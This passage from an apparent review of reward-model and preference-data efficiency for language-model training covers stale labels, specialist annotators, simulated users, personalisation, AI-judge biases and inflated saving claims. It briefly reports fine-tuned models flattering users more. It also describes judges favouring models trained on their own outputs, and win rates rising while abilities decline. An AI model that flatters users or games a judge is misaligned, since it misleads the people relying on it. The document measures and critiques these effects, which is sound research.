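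The more recent *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated improvements to conversational models in production. Its reward models were close to chance on interactive conversations from batches they hadn't trained on, and they improved on each batch once its labels were added to the training data. Labels from different periods remained consistent, which suggests that the conversations had changed rather than the annotators' standards. But interactive conversations may also be harder to judge, so the age of the training data may not fully explain the failure.

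Some methods try to adapt without new human labels. The correction in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is likely to write. This works only if the old data contain such answers. If the earlier model produced a kind of answer once in 100,000 times, a dataset of 50,000 pairs, or 100,000 answers, contains about one example. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the policy and the reward model together. This can expose the reward model to new answers, but its scores still depend on human judgments of the old ones.

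Old labels can remain useful for years, however. PRISM-X fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the pooled 2023 preferences, which were about answers from other, mostly older models. In blind tests two years later, participants saw opening answers from four models. They picked the fine-tuned model's answer 28.5% of the time and the original Llama's 22.0%. But the fine-tuned model's answers were also longer, and adjusting for length removed much of its advantage.

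Fine-tuning also made the models flatter users more and act more like a friend. Participants rated both traits higher, even after an adjustment for length. They had spent only a few minutes with each model, so their ratings don't show whether a flattering assistant serves people well after six months of use. More labels from short conversations would probably reinforce both traits. To learn about the long-term effects, a team has to ask people who have used the model for longer.

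### Subjects that need specialists

*MM-RLHF* used more than 50 human annotators, who worked for two months on questions involving images and video. Eight specialists in the field checked their work and sent poor annotations back. The researchers say they relied on people because the answers often differ in small visual details that models overlook, and they report that GPT-4o did much worse than human experts at comparing answers. GPT-4o is now an old model, so someone would have to repeat that comparison with a current model before relying on the result.

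When all the answers to a question were poor, their annotators also wrote a correct one. This step depends less on how well models judge, because labelling alone can't supply a correct answer. A stronger model might write the answer instead, but in an unfamiliar field the team would still need a specialist to check it.

The need for specialists varies between fields. Law and medicine often lack the automatic checks that exist for mathematics and code. At an illustrative $10 a label, a team could pay specialists $2,000 to judge 200 pairs, then measure how often an AI judge agrees with them. The *MM-RLHF* researchers expect a reward model to take over part of the work in future, with annotators working alongside it.

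People also raise subjects that models leave out. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o used each participant's profile to play that person in separate conversations with the same four models. It favoured familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only the real participants raised certain politically sensitive subjects, including abortion and immigration to the UK, and events too recent for GPT-4o's training data. A dataset built entirely from simulated users would lack those prompts, and later labelling could not make up for their absence.

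### Predicting preferences from a few labels

A team may not need many judgments from each person if a model can predict the rest. The personalised method in PRISM-X represents person $i$ by a vector

$$e_i = V w_i$$

where $V$ is a small set of patterns shared by everyone and $w_i$ says how much each pattern applies to this person. The model reads $e_i$ in front of the prompt, as if it were ten extra tokens. Because all participants help to determine $V$, a person's own choices only have to determine the weights. For someone who has given no labels, the method uses a generic vector, so it can't adapt to that person.

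Participants picked the personalised model's opening answer 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the model trained on everyone's pooled preferences. After full conversations, they rated it 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Movva and colleagues also found only a small gain from learning individual tastes. The gain may be small because most preferences are shared, because the pooled model already adapts when different people ask about different things, or because PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per person is too few to learn individual tastes. A diverse pooled dataset provided most of the benefit, which helps teams with limited money.

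Predicting a person's choice from a profile alone is much harder. PRISM-X gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics and statements about values and AI behaviour, then had it rank the four models.

| How the favourite of four models was predicted | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
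| The participant's own ratings from the same session | 68.8% |

Participants' ratings often disagreed with their own rankings, so no predictor could be expected to reach 100%. But 32.3% is still poor, because naming the personalised model every time would have matched 31.8% of the opening choices without using any profile.

GPT-4o did much better at predicting averages. The four models' overall strengths, estimated from its rankings, had a correlation of at least 0.98 with those estimated from human rankings. This is not a demanding test with only four models, and GPT-4o still put the top two in the wrong order when it read the real conversations. It also strongly favored whichever model came first. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last only 7%, while people showed little of this bias. Randomizing the order cancels the bias in the averages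 but not in any single prediction.

GPT-4o with a written profile is a fairly basic simulator, and researchers have since trained models specifically to imitate users. A team could use such models to rule out clearly worse candidates before it pays for human evaluation. The team would still need choices from real people in each group it cares about, to check the simulator and to notice when a group wants something the simulator doesn't predict.

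## How far can the reported savings be trusted?

Most of the studies that report large savings used AI models instead of people to label the pairs, judge the results, or both. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving. The team, at Google DeepMind, updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels instead of collecting all the labels first. The table compares this study with the main ones described earlier.

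| Study | Who supplied the labels | Who or what judged the result | Largest model trained (parameters) | Largest dataset behind the claim | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | AI models | GPT-4o | 8 billion | 12,000 pairs | Up to 3-fold |
| Ye and colleagues | People | Fixed test sets | 35 billion | 200,000 pairs | At least 40-fold |
| Deng and colleagues, on UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 billion | About 60,000 pairs | A tenth of the pairs beat the whole |
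| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Qwen 3 235B | Mostly fixed benchmarks | 8 billion | About 61,000 pairs | 6-fold |
| Aouad and colleagues | A 70-billion-parameter reward model | The same reward model | 4 billion | 300,000 pairs | None, but a law of falling returns |
| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same reward model | 9 billion | 200,000 pairs | Over 10-fold measured, 1,000-fold projected |
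| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | The same models | 7 billion | 10,000 prompts per task | None |

Only Ye and colleagues used human labels, and they tested reward models without training a policy, so none of these studies had people both supply the labels and judge the finished policy.

The models are also small by current standards, and a method can help a small model more than a large one. Shen and colleagues compared random pairs with pairs whose answers differed clearly in content. The latter often made a 350-million-parameter reward model more accurate, but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

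### How simulated annotators differ from people

Asghari and colleagues simulated the human annotator with a reward model trained on real human feedback. It draws each label at random according to the Bradley–Terry probability, so its labels are noisy, as human labels are. The researchers chose a simulator much larger than the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model they were training, so that its choices would be too complex for the smaller model to copy easily.

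This partly answers the objection that simulated preferences are too simple. But a single reward function still determines all 200,000 choices, so the data include no mistakes from fatigue or misread prompts, and no differences in preference between groups of annotators.

The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* is more consistent still, because it scores each answer without random sampling. Its labels also depend on details of the set-up. *ActiveUltraFeedback* averages the scores 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. When the judge reasoned before scoring, in 88% of cases it put all the probability on a single score for every quality it rated, and its agreement with UltraFeedback's existing labels fell from 76.7% to 73.5%.

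With the better set-up, the judge agreed with human choices on AlpacaEval 2 only 62.7% of the time. A policy could match the judge's choice on every pair and still go against the human choice on more than a third. Some of that disagreement reflects inconsistency among people. Liu and colleagues found a larger gap between models and people on subjective pairs than on objective ones, so a simulation is probably least reliable on subjective pairs, where human labels are most needed.

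Human error leaves a saving factor about the same if people mislabel treated and ordinary pairs equally often, because both kinds of label lose the same share of their value. The factor changes when the treatment makes pairs harder or easier to label. Suppose people mislabel 10% of ordinary pairs but 30% of the close pairs that a selection rule picks. A label with error rate $e$ is worth $(1-2e)^2$ clean labels, so an ordinary label is worth 0.64 and a label on a close pair 0.16. A factor of 6 measured with an error-free simulator would then shrink to 1.5. For rules that pick pairs with a large quality gap, the factor should rise instead.

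Shared biases are harder to correct for. If the simulator rates confident answers higher, for example, a method that learns faster will also learn that bias faster. When the same model judges the result, it scores the bias as an improvement. This can go so far that win rates rise while the models' general abilities decline, as Oh and colleagues observed.

### Why a judge may favour the treated model

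Length is the best-known source of bias. Chosen answers in UltraFeedback average 1,305 characters and rejected ones 1,124, so a policy trained on these pairs can learn to write longer answers, and a judge that favors long answers will score them higher. The judge that Just and colleagues instructed to favor concise answers probably had the opposite bias. Length-controlled win rates correct for length bias, but not for bias from tone or formatting.

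In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a bias that is harder to notice, in which a judge may favour a model that learned from the judge itself or from a related model. To measure it, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three original models then acted as judges, comparing the fine-tuned models' answers to 1,305 test questions.

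For two teachers $A$ and $B$, let $w_{AB}$ be the win rate of $A$'s student when $B$ is the judge, and let $\bar w_A$ be the average of $w_{AA}$ and $w_{AB}$. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA}-\bar w_A}{\bar w_A} + \frac{w_{BB}-\bar w_B}{\bar w_B}\right)$$

If the students are equally good, a score of 20% means that each wins 60% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other teacher.

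With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so the result near zero doesn't rule out a bias that GPT-4o and Llama share.

The researchers then varied the training method and the relation between teacher and judge, with Mistral models as students and GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers. The last column converts each score into the win rate a student would get from the judge related to its teacher if both students were equally good.

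| How the student learned | Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score | Win rate with the related judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | Same model | 23.6% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | The teacher had learned from the judge's answers | 22.3% | 61.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | Same family, same series | 8.9% | 54.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51.4% |
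| DPO on the teacher's labels | Same model | 5.2% | 52.6% |
| Examples in the prompt, no training | Same model | −2.7% | 48.7% |

The DPO result is the closest to the experiments on preference data. An advantage of 2.6 points is much smaller than the lead of about 10 points that rationale-trained policies had over plain DPO. Both kinds of policy learned from the same labels, so most of the leakage should cancel out. The rationales also came from Mistral, which is unrelated to the judge. *RLTHF* likewise used a judge from a different company than the labelling model.

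But leakage may be higher than 5.2% on other datasets. In this DPO test, the teachers only labelled answers that various other models had written. If the chosen answers also come from the judge's family, the student learns that family's style as well as its choices, and leakage could be closer to the fine-tuning results. Selecting pairs might also increase leakage. Deng and colleagues kept the pairs whose GPT-4 labels were easiest to predict, which could make the training set reflect GPT-4's particular preferences more strongly, and a GPT-4 model then judged the result.

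Recognition doesn't seem to explain why judges favour their students. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as chance. But a small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teacher. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 as one of the judges, another model rewrote the answers without changing their meaning. Removing the original style lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%.

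Paraphrasing the answers does not reliably remove this bias, though. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT output. GPT-4's errors favoured that model by 17.8 points, and by 18.7 points after the answers were paraphrased. Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples cut the bias to 7.3 points.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

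A saving measured in reward-model accuracy is useful mainly if the more accurate model also trains a better policy. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 83.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 74.4% for the Qwen judge used in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Yet *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports that in early experiments, policies trained on Skywork's labels became significantly worse, which is why it used Qwen. It doesn't report how much worse. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork model, had used it to improve a policy, so high accuracy evidently helps in some training set-ups and not in others.

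The paper's main results allow a broader check, because the researchers used each of ten datasets to train both a reward model and a DPO policy. Across all ten, there is almost no correlation (−0.08) between the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 and the policy's average gain. Without the unlabelled Qwen pairs, which suited only DPO, the correlation rises to 0.75. Reward model accuracy is therefore a fair guide to a dataset's value for DPO, unless the dataset is of an unusual kind. However, this comparison tests only the datasets, because the DPO policies were never trained against the reward models.

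When Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random, rewards shrank but accuracy barely changed. Another common measure, calibration error, even improved. It is the average gap between the probabilities a reward model predicts and how often those predictions come true. With 30% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 in one case, because the model had become less confident.

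### How a weak baseline inflates the saving

An example with invented numbers shows how much a saving factor depends on the ordinary curve. A policy trained on 5,000 treated pairs has a win rate of 60%, and one trained on 5,000 ordinary pairs has a win rate of 57%. The three rows show what might happen as the team adds ordinary pairs.

| Ordinary training (invented) | 5,000 pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | Saving factor |
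|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves steadily | 57% | 60% | 63% | 66% | 69% | 2 |
| Improves slowly | 57% | 57.75% | 58.5% | 59.25% | 60% | 16 |
| Improves, then declines | 57% | 58% | 57% | 55% | 53% | None, since it never catches up |

The treatment adds three points in every row. In the last row, a paper could report a saving of "more than 16-fold", although the real finding is that ordinary training went wrong. If better settings raised every figure in the second row by 1.5 points without improving the treated policy, ordinary training would reach 60% at 20,000 pairs, and the factor would drop from 16 to 4.

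Several published baselines resemble the lower rows, including plain DPO in the experiments by Just and colleagues and DPO on random pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Shen and colleagues found that training on 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs beat training on 140,000 HH pairs. The usual calculation gives a saving factor of more than 14 even here, where nobody had cleaned, selected or explained any of the pairs.

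The baseline of Asghari and colleagues improves with more labels, but it is handicapped because all its answers come from the starting model, so it never gets labels on the kind of answers that the improved policy writes. In the new method, the current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the method collects a label on the pair whose outcome an ensemble of 100 small networks disagrees about most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new method matched the baseline's performance at 200,000.

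Part of this tenfold saving comes from labelling fresh answers rather than from how the pairs were selected. Versions that updated the policy along the way but picked pairs at random also did much better than the baseline. A team that already collects labels on its latest model's answers, as Meta did for Llama 2, can therefore expect to save less than tenfold. The selection rule resembles InfoMax, which did worse than random selection for DPO when the answers came from 30 different models.

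The 1,000-fold figure is a projection. The researchers fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels. The exponent $b$ determines how fast the win rate approaches 100%. If the new method has exponent $b_1$ and the baseline $b_2$, setting the two curves equal shows that the saving factor grows in proportion to $n^{\,b_1/b_2-1}$. For it to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, $b_1$ has to be about 2.2 times $b_2$. If the true ratio were 1.9, the factor at a million labels would be about 340, and if it were 2.5, about 3,500. The projection also assumes that the baseline would keep following its curve up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment.
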